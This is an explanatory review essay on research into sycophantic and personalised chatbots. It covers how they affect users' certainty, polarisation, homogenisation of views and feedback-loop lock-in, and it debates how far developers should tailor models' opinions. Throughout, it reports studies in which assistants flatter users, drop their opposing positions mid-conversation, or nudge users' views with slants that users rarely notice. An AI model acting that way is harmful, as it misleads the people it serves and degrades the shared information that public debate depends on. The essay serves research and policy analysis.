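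That account also helps to reconcile the experiment with Batista and Griffiths' model. Dana drew the wrong conclusion from her ten cities because she was counting them, and a skewed selection distorts a count. In an argument, though, one good objection can outweigh the familiar points in favour, however many the assistant supplies. So an assistant that mentions the other side briefly may do little harm when it offers reasons, but much more when it offers examples or statistics as if they were typical.

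One worrying result of the experiment was that the ordinary chatbot made people 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations more certain that their final choice was the best one. Some of that added certainty was justified, because their accuracy also improved. But the more sycophantic version raised certainty further while improving accuracy less, although the difference in accuracy was not always significant. This is roughly what Batista and Griffiths predict. However, the ordinary chatbot didn't make people more confident that their initial leaning had been right, so the extra certainty was not simply attachment to their first idea.

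Conlon and Schwardmann described the tasks to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3 per cent wrongly predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would polarise choices. The fairest comparison with those predictions uses people's certainty about their choices instead of the yes-or-no choices themselves, because a person already leaning towards yes has no more extreme answer to give. The effect on this measure is smaller, at −0.134, but still in the opposite direction to the forecast.

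The researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, and all of them gave more supporting than opposing considerations. The ordinary chatbot in the experiment was more sycophantic than about two-thirds of these models. The answers were only two sentences long, and longer answers may differ.

### How far the results conflict

The experiments differ in what they measured and which chatbots they used, so many of their results don't contradict each other.

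| Study | Outcome | Ordinary chatbot | Chatbot instructed to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | Extremity and certainty of political attitudes | No effect | Both rose |
| Cheng and colleagues | Conviction of being right in a quarrel | – | Higher than with a critical chatbot |
| Batista and Griffiths | Confidence in a guess about numbers | Rose over three rounds | Rose over three rounds when examples fitted the guess |
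| Conlon and Schwardmann | Gap between opposed choices | Smaller than with no chatbot | About the same as with no chatbot |
| Naveed and Fain | How often people changed their opinion on a policy | No significant difference from other versions | No significant difference from other versions |

None of these experiments found that an ordinary chatbot made people's opinions more extreme than having no chatbot. Chatbots instructed to be sycophantic strengthened political attitudes in Rathje and colleagues' experiments but did not polarise choices in Conlon and Schwardmann's.

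There are several plausible reasons for that disagreement. People who have argued about guns for years may learn little from a chatbot's objections, while someone with an unfamiliar investment problem may learn a lot. A bad choice in many of the 30 tasks also cost money, whereas stating a stronger opinion is free. Political opinions are part of many people's identity too, and Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may well be more polarising on such topics. Measure R falls between the gun and investment examples, because Dana has firm views about landlords but may know very little about how the measure would work.

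An agreeing assistant may also preserve people's certainty more than it increases it. Rathje and colleagues' disagreeable chatbots made people less certain. Similarly, in Naveed and Fain's experiment, people who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinion than those who talked to the ordinary one. That experiment had only about 50 people per version, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on the opinions themselves.

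If an agreeing assistant does entrench beliefs, the harm depends on what the assistant replaces. A user who would otherwise have consulted nobody loses nothing, but one who used to ask a friend who disagreed with her no longer hears from the person most likely to make her reconsider.

### When the assistant moves instead of the user

An assistant that disagrees at first may not keep disagreeing. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o argue against 166 people on 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. In one group the chatbot had no information about the person, and in another it had a profile that included the person's demographics, general opinions and initial view of the topic. A control group read a fixed statement opposing their view and could search the web.

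| Group | Average change in the person's opinion | Average change in the model's position |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 0.75 | 0 |
| Chatbot without a profile | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Chatbot with a profile | 0.93 | 1.48 |

People who debated a chatbot did not change their opinions significantly more than people who read the statement. The models' positions moved a lot, usually towards neutral rather than all the way to the user's side. Without a profile, the average gap between person and model fell from 3.5 points to 1.7 on a five-point scale. Participants noticed that the gap had narrowed but underestimated by how much.

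Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalisation increased the changes in both people's opinions and the model's position, but the evidence is thin. The extra change in people's opinions was well within the margin of error, and the extra change in the model's position had a p-value of about 0.1, based on the published averages and spreads.

The experiment also can't show whether anyone's beliefs became entrenched, because it measured how far people moved but not in which direction. Someone whose view hardened against the chatbot would count the same as someone it had persuaded. The experiment does show that a model's opposing position can soften within a single conversation. Arguments, emotional appeals and personal stories each shifted the model about 40 per cent of the time. If Dana tells a sceptical assistant about a neighbour's eviction, it may concede a general point about rent caps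 that one eviction can't establish.

### Weeks instead of minutes

Most of these experiments measured people's views immediately after one short conversation, so they provide little evidence about whether the effect lasts. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had several conversations within about an hour, and the moderating effect was no weaker in the last five tasks than in the first five. But each conversation was about a new problem, so it could not reinforce an earlier opinion.

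Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Participants in three groups each had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and a fourth group had no chatbot. The topics were personal dilemmas in which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views than people who used the neutral one, though they were more certain than those who used the challenging one. Certainty stayed flat or declined slightly over the three weeks. Intellectual humility, which includes a willingness to accept that one might be wrong, was also about the same with the sycophantic and neutral chatbots. If agreement steadily entrenched beliefs about personal matters, there should have been some sign of it after 12 conversations.

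People did feel increasingly understood by the chatbot, and by the end those with the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with others. These results are better evidence that people would keep using an agreeable assistant than that it would entrench their beliefs. Continued use could entrench beliefs if people eventually stopped consulting friends who disagreed with them.

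The chatbots in that trial retained nothing between conversations. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbot memory with 992 people who discussed their relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a long survey, and a third had no personal information.

People felt closer to all three chatbots as the days passed. Personalisation made no difference to this, and it didn't make people more willing to accept impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. After the first session, people with the personalised chatbots were less inclined to follow the advice. This may reflect the instructions about personalising that both of those chatbots received. It can't be an effect of memory, because the memory chatbot had nothing stored yet.

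Memory did seem to encourage people to reveal more. The number of personal details people shared in a conversation rose by about 0.16 a day without personalisation and 0.25 a day with memory. This result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests, so it needs repeating. If it holds, an assistant that remembers Dana would learn about her faster and could tailor more of its answers to her. But Akbulut and colleagues do not report whether anyone's opinions changed, and five days of relationship advice is very different from months of political conversation.

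A small effect could still become large over that time, depending on how much of it survives between conversations. Suppose that each conversation moves Dana's opinion by *s* points and that a fraction ρ of her accumulated shift remains by the next one. After *n* conversations, the total is

$$S_n = s\,\frac{1 - \rho^{\,n}}{1 - \rho}$$

which levels off at *s*/(1 − ρ). With a shift of 0.05 points on a seven-point scale, the total never exceeds 0.1 points if half of it survives, but it approaches a full point if 95 per cent survives.

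The shift per conversation might also grow. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a model in which an assistant affirms a user's hunch, the user returns with a bolder version, and the assistant affirms that too, so even a perfect Bayesian can end up falsely certain. The shift could just as well shrink if Dana runs out of new arguments or learns to discount her assistant's praise.

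Ibrahim and colleagues' trial lasted three weeks, but the assistant had no memory. Akbulut and colleagues tested an assistant with memory for only five days. Neither trial was about politics. To estimate *s* and ρ for an assistant like Dana's, researchers would have to measure the same people's political opinions repeatedly over months, with memory switched on for some and off for others.

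## Homogenisation and fragmentation across a population

Following the same people for months would show whether assistants entrench individual beliefs, but not whether assistants make a city's residents think alike or leave them with less in common. People call both outcomes a loss of diversity, although they are nearly opposites.

### Variety within people and between people

Suppose five residents hold views on rent caps at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, where −2 is strongly against and 2 is strongly in favour. Each of them meets the same number of views in a month, from assistants, newspapers and friends. The variance of all those views is their average squared distance from the mean, and it splits exactly into two parts:

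$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Var}(X_i)}_{\text{within people}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\bar{x}_i-\bar{x})^2}_{\text{between people}}$$

Here Var(*Xᵢ*) is the variance of the views that person *i* meets, *x̄ᵢ* is the average of those views, and *x̄* is the average for everyone.

| What each resident meets | Within people | Between people | Total |
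|---|---|---|---|
| All five positions, equally often | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Only their own position | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Only position 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each resident read only their own position, their combined reading would be as varied as if each read all five. But they would not hear the arguments for the other positions. PRISK's measure of missing options covers only the variety in what each person reads.

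In practice, tailoring is partial. Suppose a share *t* of the views each resident sees matches their own position, and the rest are spread evenly over the scale. The variance between residents is then 2*t*², and the variance within them averages 2 − 2*t*². Variance between residents makes up only 1 per cent of the total if *t* is a tenth, and 25 per cent if *t* is a half.

The Princeton audits of real ChatGPT accounts suggest that, by one rough measure, its memory hardly divided its users. Before the election, the answers it gave Democrats and Republicans differed in slant by 0.19 standard deviations. If the two groups are equally numerous, that gap accounts for (0.19/2)², or about 0.9 per cent, of the variance in slant.

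Variance can miss fragmentation, however, because it measures positions and not arguments. Suppose Dana's assistant gives her two arguments for rent caps and two against, and her landlord's assistant gives him two of each, but all eight arguments are different. Both saw a balanced set, so the variance between them is zero, yet they share no arguments. A simple measure of overlap is the number of arguments both people saw divided by the number that at least one of them saw. Dana and her landlord score 0/8. If they had two arguments in common, they would score 2/6.

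### Views met and views held

Homogenisation concerns the views people hold. It needs a separate measurement because people don't automatically adopt the views they meet. Suppose each of the five residents moves halfway towards the average of the positions they meet. If everyone meets all five positions, they end up at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the variance of their views falls from 2 to 0.5. If everyone meets only position 1, they end up between −0.5 and 1.5, and the variance again falls to 0.5. If each resident meets only their own position, nobody moves and the variance stays at 2.

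So disagreement could fall because residents heard every position or because they all heard the same one. The average differs between the two cases, staying at 0 for residents who meet all five positions and rising to 0.5 for those who meet only position 1.

The average opinion can also shift without homogenisation. If a slanted assistant moved every resident half a point in favour of rent caps, the residents would disagree with one another as much as before. An average shift alone therefore does not show that people's views became more alike.

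### When one slant reaches everyone

Language models could realistically expose many people to the same slant. Millions of people use the same few models, whose default opinions mostly lean the same way, and training on pooled preferences favours the majority's answer. Several experiments have tested whether a slant in a model's text changes readers' opinions.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others used a GPT-3 writing assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Half of these people received suggestions in favour of social media, and the other half received suggestions against it.

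People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those without an assistant to argue in their posts that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely by themselves, so the effect did not come only from accepting text to finish quickly. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had used no assistant. The two assistants moved survey answers in opposite directions, by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations.

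Few participants noticed the slant. Of those whose own view matched it, 10 per cent found the assistant's suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those whose view it contradicted.

The researchers deliberately made the slant strong to test what such a tool could do. In early trials, the model switched to the participant's side whenever the participant argued firmly for the other view, so the researchers inserted a hidden reminder of the intended opinion before the participant's latest sentence. An ordinary writing assistant without that reminder might offer many users suggestions that match their own opinions, rather than push everyone the same way.

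In 2026 Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published a larger follow-up in *Science Advances*. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people in two experiments wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. On a five-point scale, those who saw slanted suggestions were almost half a point closer to the assistant's position afterwards than those who saw none. Even people who accepted none of the suggested text shifted. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

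UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, which draws on the news agency dpa, adds that the assistant took left-wing positions on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right-wing positions on fracking and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. It shifted people's views both left and right, and did so more than similar suggestions shown as fixed text.

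Warnings before or after the task made no difference, but accounts differ on how specific the warnings were. Science News compares the warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, the researcher Mor Naaman says the team told people that the AI would be biased, or had been. If Naaman is right, the result is hard to reconcile with Batista and Griffiths' model, in which people stop learning from evidence once they know that someone selected it to fit a conclusion.

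Both experiments used a slant that somebody had added. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) also tested a model's default slant. They had 1,912 Americans read summaries of two events, the 1919 Seattle general strike and student protests in 1968 that demanded teaching on the history of ethnic minorities. Some read Wikipedia's account. Others read one by GPT-4o, which was given either no political instructions or instructions to write from a liberal or conservative viewpoint. All versions were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate.

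| Summary | Average opinion (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries made readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia did, but when Shu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they found no significant effect in any group. The groups may have been too small to reveal an effect, or the people who read each version may have differed in ideology. But the researchers also found moderate statistical support for there being no effect within the groups, which makes the overall result less secure.

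The results for the deliberately slanted summaries are more useful for judging homogenisation. The liberal version moved liberals by 0.205 points, moderates by 0.177 and conservatives by 0.190, so the distance between liberals and conservatives hardly changed. The conservative version moved conservatives by 0.173 points in the conservative direction and had no significant effect on liberals or moderates, which would widen the distance.

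A small common slant can still change the result of a vote. Suppose opinion on Measure R follows a bell curve, with half the voters on each side. A slant that moves everybody 0.14 standard deviations in favour raises support from 50 to 55.6 per cent. If tailored assistants instead move supporters 0.14 standard deviations further in favour and opponents the same distance further against, the vote stays at 50–50, but the two sides end up further apart and compromise becomes harder.

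That example assumes the shift reaches every voter and lasts until polling day. Shu and colleagues measured opinions straight after the reading, on only two events. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, a press release about the study, includes a comment that the effects are modest but could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. Whether they compound depends on how much of each shift lasts, which is also true of the hardening of one person's beliefs. Wikipedia and the chatbot are both sources that very many people share, so replacing one with the other could move public opinion without reducing the number of viewpoints people meet. Homogenisation is a greater risk when one assistant replaces many different newspapers, teachers and friends.

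### The argument about common ground

The worry about fragmentation is older than language models. In *Republic.com* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein considered what might happen if readers could filter their news in advance and receive a "Daily Me". He argued that a democracy needs people to come across material they would not have chosen, and to share enough experiences to understand one another and tackle problems together.

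People can have common ground in this sense and still disagree. Dana and her landlord can vote opposite ways on Measure R while both knowing the city's vacancy rate, the measure's main exemptions and the other side's best argument. If Dana's assistant tells her only about evictions and his tells him only about repair costs, each may be well informed and still not understand the other's vote.

Mistakes in tailored answers can also go uncorrected. If Dana's assistant gets the size of the rent cap wrong in a private answer, nobody else can notice, whereas thousands of people would see the same mistake in the local paper and somebody would write in to correct it.

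The evidence on online echo chambers is disputed. The usual reply to concerns about them is that, when measured, they have often turned out smaller than people feared, because most people get news from several places and meet opposing views in some of them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) cites experiments and observational studies in which recommendation systems entrenched or polarised opinions, along with studies that found the opposite, and notes that systematic reviews have not reached a definite conclusion.

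Even a settled answer about news feeds might not apply to assistants. Qiu and colleagues point out that recommendation systems optimise for each user, while developers have mostly trained language models on all users' combined preferences. On that view, today's assistants are more likely to create one large echo chamber than many small ones, and personalising them would break up the large one. The slight lean in the Princeton audits is consistent with this view, at least for political slant.

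On the other hand, a reader usually knows whether her newspaper is left-wing or right-wing and can allow for it. Most people in the writing-assistant experiments thought slanted suggestions were balanced. An assistant could also combine both problems by pushing everyone towards the same conclusion with reasons chosen for each person. It could tell Dana that the cap protects tenants and tell her landlord that it reduces turnover. They would then both support Measure R but share no reason for doing so.

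### Simulated group discussions

Giving everyone in one town one kind of assistant and everyone in a similar town another would be very hard, so some researchers simulate the residents with language models. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, ran 50,000 simulated group discussions of 50 controversial statements, such as whether parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. They repeated the simulations with three models, one each from Europe, China and the United States.

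Each simulated person had a profile with traits such as religion, age and political leaning. In every round, each person gave a rating, from strongly agree to strongly disagree, with a brief explanation, and heard another group member's rating and explanation. In most settings they also heard from a simulated assistant. Each person remembered their last four encounters. Mixed groups had seven members, some with quite different profiles, and like-minded groups had four very similar members.

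The researchers told the assistant to agree with the user, disagree or stay neutral. They also varied whether it saw nothing about the user, the user's profile or the user's latest answer. Their measure of influence was

$$\text{influence} = \left|\,\text{average final rating without assistant} - \text{average final rating with assistant}\,\right|$$

averaged over the statements and models. In mixed groups, a neutral assistant that knew nothing about the user had an influence of 0.069 points on the five-point scale. A disagreeing assistant scored 0.123 without information about the user and 0.211 with a profile. A profile also made an agreeing assistant significantly more influential, but it made no significant difference to a neutral one.

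Knowing the user's own answer was much less useful to the assistant. A disagreeing assistant scored 0.098 when it saw the answer, compared with 0.123 without any information. Grisold and Schneider suggest that a profile lets the assistant choose arguments that fit the person. If they are right, the information that helps Dana's assistant explain things to her would also help it change her mind.

The neutral assistant had more influence in like-minded groups than in mixed ones (0.123 points versus 0.069). The suggested reason is that similar people push each other towards extremes, and a neutral assistant moderates them. That is plausible, but the measure can't confirm it because it ignores the direction of influence, as Grisold and Schneider acknowledge.

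Using absolute differences is also a problem because two runs of the same discussion would differ slightly by chance even without an assistant. The Princeton audits subtracted this variation, but Grisold and Schneider report no such comparison, so part of the neutral assistant's score may be noise. The estimated effect of the profile is more reliable, since noise should affect the assistants with and without a profile about equally.

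The influence scores also can't show homogenisation. That would require comparing the spread of ratings with and without an assistant, both within and between groups. Grisold and Schneider warn that making every assistant neutral could reduce the diversity of views, even if it restrained extreme ones.

### The lock-in hypothesis

A simulated discussion ends after a few rounds, but developers keep training new versions of real models on the conversations and choices of people whom earlier versions may have influenced. Qiu and colleagues call the possible result lock-in, a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and very hard to change. They hypothesise that the loop between people and models will eventually lock a population into false beliefs.

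In their mathematical model, a group of users and one assistant estimate an unknown number, such as how many flats Measure R would add or remove. Each user makes a new but imperfect observation in every round. The assistant combines all the users' estimates, and each user then combines the assistant's estimate with their own observations. The assistant's estimate is partly based on what the users told it, but they treat it as an independent source and so count the same evidence repeatedly.

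Let λ₁ be the weight the assistant gives to each user's confidence, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the assistant's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. With *N* − 1 users, the group is certain to miss the truth in the long run if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

and certain to reach it otherwise. To see why, suppose there are 100 users, both weights are 0.2, and each user has one unit of confidence that came from the assistant. The assistant counts each unit as 0.2, which makes 20 in total. Each user counts those 20 as 4. One unit of confidence has become four without any new evidence, and after another round trip it becomes 16. New observations add only a fixed amount per round, so they can never catch up with the errors in the earliest ones. If both weights are 0.05, one unit comes back as a quarter of a unit, the echo dies away, and the group finds the right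 answer.

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in, and with millions of users, tiny weights would be enough. This assumes that the assistant adds up its users' confidence. If it averaged their confidence instead, λ₁ would be 1/100 and the left side of the condition would be just λ₂, so lock-in would require users to trust the assistant more than they trust themselves. Adding is correct when the users' evidence is independent, but the loop makes it dependent. Lock-in therefore depends largely on how much more confident a model becomes when many people repeat something it told them. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust tends to fall as groups grow, since a poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a conversation with five friends.

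Qiu and colleagues correctly say that personalisation would only shrink the echo chamber to the size of one user, and that lock-in can happen with any number of users. But with one user, the same formula gives the condition λ₁λ₂ > 1, which is much harder to meet. Either Dana or her assistant would have to trust the other more than itself. A sycophantic assistant might do so, and if it gives her view a weight of 2 while she gives its view 0.6, the product is 1.2 and the pair locks in. If many residents had assistants like that, each resident could become certain of a different mistake, so the population would not become homogeneous.

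The model's users never talk to one another. It also leaves out other forces that Qiu and colleagues say could prevent lock-in, including fact-checking and abilities that language models gain without learning from people.

In one simulation, GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people and the authority they consulted. The people began with views taken from a Reddit debating forum on subjects such as population decline. In each round, the authority read everybody's views and announced a combined view, and the people updated their own according to how much they had been told to trust it. On all four subjects tested, opinion converged near one end of the scale. On one subject, the group began split between two camps, and after 200 rounds nearly everyone held the same view. The simulation supplied no new outside facts, though, so nothing could have corrected a mistaken group.

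### Signs of lock-in in real conversations

For evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues turned to WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They extracted the concepts in the users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and paid most attention to those related to morality, politics or religion. They then measured how closely related the concepts were:

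$$D = 1 - \frac{\log \mathbb{E}\big[\,|T| / |T_{u,v}|\,\big]}{\log |T|}$$

where |*T*| is the size of the whole tree and |*T*ᵤ,ᵥ| is the size of the smallest branch containing two randomly chosen concepts, *u* and *v*. A score of 1 means that the concepts are unrelated, and 0 means that they are all identical. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, a set whose pairs typically share a branch of 100 would score 0.5.

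Diversity on these value-related subjects fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. In all three cases with enough data, the trend turned downwards when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active 1 per cent of users and adjusted for time, language and other differences. All six variants of this analysis suggested a loss of diversity after new model versions arrived, but only two results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

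The turning points are suggestive because most other influences change gradually. But a new version also has different strengths, which could change what people use it for. Qiu and colleagues say they don't yet know why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary.

The measure also depends more on which subjects people discuss than on their opinions about them. Two users who argue opposite sides of the abortion debate would look very similar because they mention closely related concepts, while two who agree about everything but ask about different subjects would look diverse. A fall in the score could therefore mean that users are asking about fewer things, even if they disagree as much as ever. To test for homogenisation, researchers would have to survey the users' opinions.

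### How simulated people differ from real ones

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether simulated people influence one another as real people do. It uses data on 341 participants from an earlier experiment on immigration and on oil and fuel. Each participant had rated a political statement, seen other people's ratings, had a chance to change their own, and chosen whom to follow. Twelve models then went through the same steps, each playing every participant based on that person's demographics and personality scores.

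The models conformed too much. The researchers measured the correlation between how far a person's rating was from the others' average and how far the person then moved towards it. This correlation was about 0.32 among real participants and higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight. The highest was 0.55, for a small Llama model. Larger models were not reliably more realistic.

Most of the models were also less inclined than real participants to follow like-minded people. Real participants followed people whose ratings differed from their own by 0.95 points on average. The difference was greater for seven of the nine models that could complete this step, and reached 1.6 points for the small Llama model.

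In a simulated city, these errors would make homogenisation look more likely than it is, because residents give in to others too easily, and fragmentation look less likely, because residents don't seek out people like themselves. Earlier work is consistent with this. According to *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), Chuang and colleagues found in 2024 that networks of simulated people drifted towards an accurate consensus and split into camps only when the prompt told them to favour information that confirmed their views. Grisold and Schneider based their set-up partly on that study. The consensus in Qiu and colleagues' simulation may also be partly due to how readily these models agree.

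*Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, notes that language models can reproduce the pattern of results in human experiments but often exaggerate the size of the effects. A simulation that matches a group's average behaviour can still misrepresent its members. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), cooperation among simulated players of a repeated game declined early and then levelled off, as it did among real players. But the simulated players varied less than real people and responded differently to what their neighbours had done.

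Proma and colleagues gave their models only short profiles and tested no commercial ones, so better simulations may be possible. Their results don't affect Qiu and colleagues' mathematical argument, which involves no simulated people. That argument depends on how much weight real users give to a model's views and how much weight real training gives to users' views, and nobody has measured either.

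## How far a model's opinions should be tailored

People disagree about what companies owe their users, and about how much one person's wishes should count against the quality of public debate. Even complete evidence about how tailored answers affect people would therefore not settle how far developers should tailor them.

### The case for tailoring

One argument for tailoring is that a model's default opinions already favour some groups, so it might as well reflect the user's values instead. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, call ordinary preference training "implicit personalisation", because it fits a model to the people who rate its answers. A few raters can supply much of the data. In one OpenAI project, five contractors supplied half of it, and in one Anthropic project, about 20 workers supplied 80 per cent.

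But a developer can also correct a bad default for everyone, without knowing anything about Dana. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study, co-written by the political economist Andrew Hall, in which users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the result.

A second argument is that no default can be neutral. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) concede in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that even a model that presents many viewpoints may never be completely neutral. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) supports this, since even the sample answers the company wrote to illustrate its standard of objectivity did not get a perfect score on its own test.

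Some default answers are more slanted than others. An answer that gives the main arguments for and against Measure R is closer to neutral than one that gives only the tenants' side, and a question about the city's current vacancy rate is factual, so it leaves little room for slant. Tailoring doesn't remove the need for judgment about what to include, since someone still has to decide which parts of Dana's profile should affect her answers.

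The third argument is that people may choose their own tools, as they choose their newspapers. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) lists greater control among the benefits of personalisation. This argument would still apply if the default were perfectly fair, so it is probably the best of the three. However, it only justifies tailoring that people have chosen. Dana chooses to buy a left-wing newspaper, but she hasn't chosen tailoring when a memory feature infers her politics from a question about an eviction notice. Kirk and colleagues warn that such inferences can categorise people without their consent, and that users whom the default fits badly may have to do the most work to correct it.

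### The case against tailoring

Critics can argue that tailoring hides a model's slant from its users. In the writing-assistant experiments, people were much less likely to notice unbalanced suggestions when they agreed with them. This is compatible with Hall's finding that users see a slant in popular models, because a default that leans left will strike many conservatives as wrong, and they can complain about it or discount it. Tailoring removes the disagreement that alerts users to a slant, whatever their politics.

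Liberals may also miss the slant of a left-leaning default, but outsiders can check a common default more easily than tailored answers. Anyone with an account can test the default, whereas the Princeton audits needed about 160 people's accounts to measure how ChatGPT's memory affected its answers.

Another argument is that people's immediate preferences may differ from those they would have on reflection. Dana might sincerely say that she wants to hear good objections to her views, then keep picking the answer that agrees with her. A model trained on her choices learns only her preference for agreement. Kirk and colleagues do not claim that users would, on reflection, endorse the result of personalisation, particularly when a system learns from implicit signals.

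This argument risks letting a company decide what its users really want. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a similar reason for having models follow instructions. If models obeyed only the instructions OpenAI considered good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A simple way to avoid this is to ask users in advance. Dana could decide, when nothing is at stake, that she always wants the best objection to her view, and the developer could give that decision more weight than her later choices between answers.

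Finally, public debate needs shared information. Kirk and colleagues connect this concern to the philosophers Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas, whose views may together support the idea that personal choices should enhance the common good. They contrast this with John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which could permit personalisation as long as it harms nobody else. Fragmentation is hard to judge by Mill's principle because no single tailored answer does noticeable harm. The debate over Measure R barely suffers if Dana is the only voter who hears just stories about evictions, but it could suffer a great deal if every voter hears different evidence.

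However, voters can also get common material from local papers, official guides and public meetings, and an assistant that gives everyone the same conclusion could make their opinions more alike. The case for having assistants provide common material is therefore most convincing where they are replacing those other sources. Even there, it supports giving everyone the same facts and arguments, but not the same conclusion.

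Overall, these arguments support tailoring that users openly request much more than they support choosing evidence to suit an inferred opinion.

### Who sets the limits

Kirk and colleagues divide the decision between society, companies and users. Their 2023 framework has three tiers:

1. Immutable restrictions cover output that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content or threats of violence. The company that provides the model has to enforce them.
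2. Optional restrictions and requirements reflect the values of the company that provides the model or of the company that builds an application with it.
3. Tailored requirements are the user's own preferences.

A lower tier cannot override a higher one. The 2024 version keeps this order and describes the user's freedom as whatever the model's abilities, the law and the provider's rules allow.

The second tier matters most for political opinions, because a slanted answer about rent control is rarely illegal. A company can forbid some kinds of answer and require others. Kirk and colleagues give the example of requiring several viewpoints when someone asks whether cannabis should be legal. If a company applied the same rule to rent caps, Dana could ask for shorter or plainer answers but could not have the landlords' arguments left out. Another company might have no such rule. Kirk and colleagues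 accept that one developer might let a model adopt far-left or far-right values while another permits only centrist positions.

The framework therefore specifies who decides on political tailoring but not how much is right. It also relies on companies to protect common ground while they compete for users. Kirk and colleagues expect that personalisation could become an important way for providers to stand out, so a company that insists on showing users opposing arguments might lose customers to one that doesn't.

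Every application built on a widely used model inherits the model provider's restrictions, which Kirk and colleagues see as both an opportunity and a threat. A good rule about balance would improve many products at once, but a bad one would be hard for their users to avoid.

### Safeguards within an answer

Hwang and colleagues propose two changes to a model's answers to guard against echo chambers. The first is to show a group's answer beside the personal one, such as what an average Democrat with similar demographics would think and why. If Dana's group also favours rent caps, the group's answer may just repeat her personal one. Showing her what landlords think would do more to broaden her view. The model's account of either group could also be a stereotype, so a real poll would be better where one exists.

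The second safeguard is to name the past opinion that influenced the answer, so that the user can reconsider it. An assistant might tell Dana that its answer reflects her earlier support for tenants' rights. A developer can see which opinions the software put in the prompt, but not which of them changed the answer. To find out, the developer could generate the answer several times with an opinion and several times without it. If the conclusion usually changes, the assistant is right to say that the opinion influenced the answer.

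Hwang and colleagues did not test whether either safeguard affects what users believe. The nearest evidence comes from Williams-Ceci and colleagues' writing-assistant experiments, in which warning people about bias did not reduce the assistant's influence. Naming a specific opinion is more informative than a general warning, so it might work better, but the failure of those warnings is a good reason to test it before relying on it. Hall's study of more neutral prompts concerns perceived slant and trust, not effects on users' beliefs. People who trust an answer more might also be more easily influenced by it.

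Kelley and Riedl propose that a model adapt its tone to the user but not its judgement. Experiments by Rathje and colleagues support this only indirectly, because their chatbots did not use personal profiles. Developers could also have a model check its drafts for signs that it is mirroring the user, which Jain and colleagues suggest models may be able to detect.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues ask the broader question of how one model can serve people who disagree, and they describe three ways to do it.

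An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. For a question *x*, the window is

$$W(x) = \{\, y \in \mathcal{Y} \mid (x, y) \in \mathcal{R} \,\}$$

where 𝒴 is the set of possible answers and ℛ is the set of question–answer pairs that count as reasonable. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant share of the population would agree with it.

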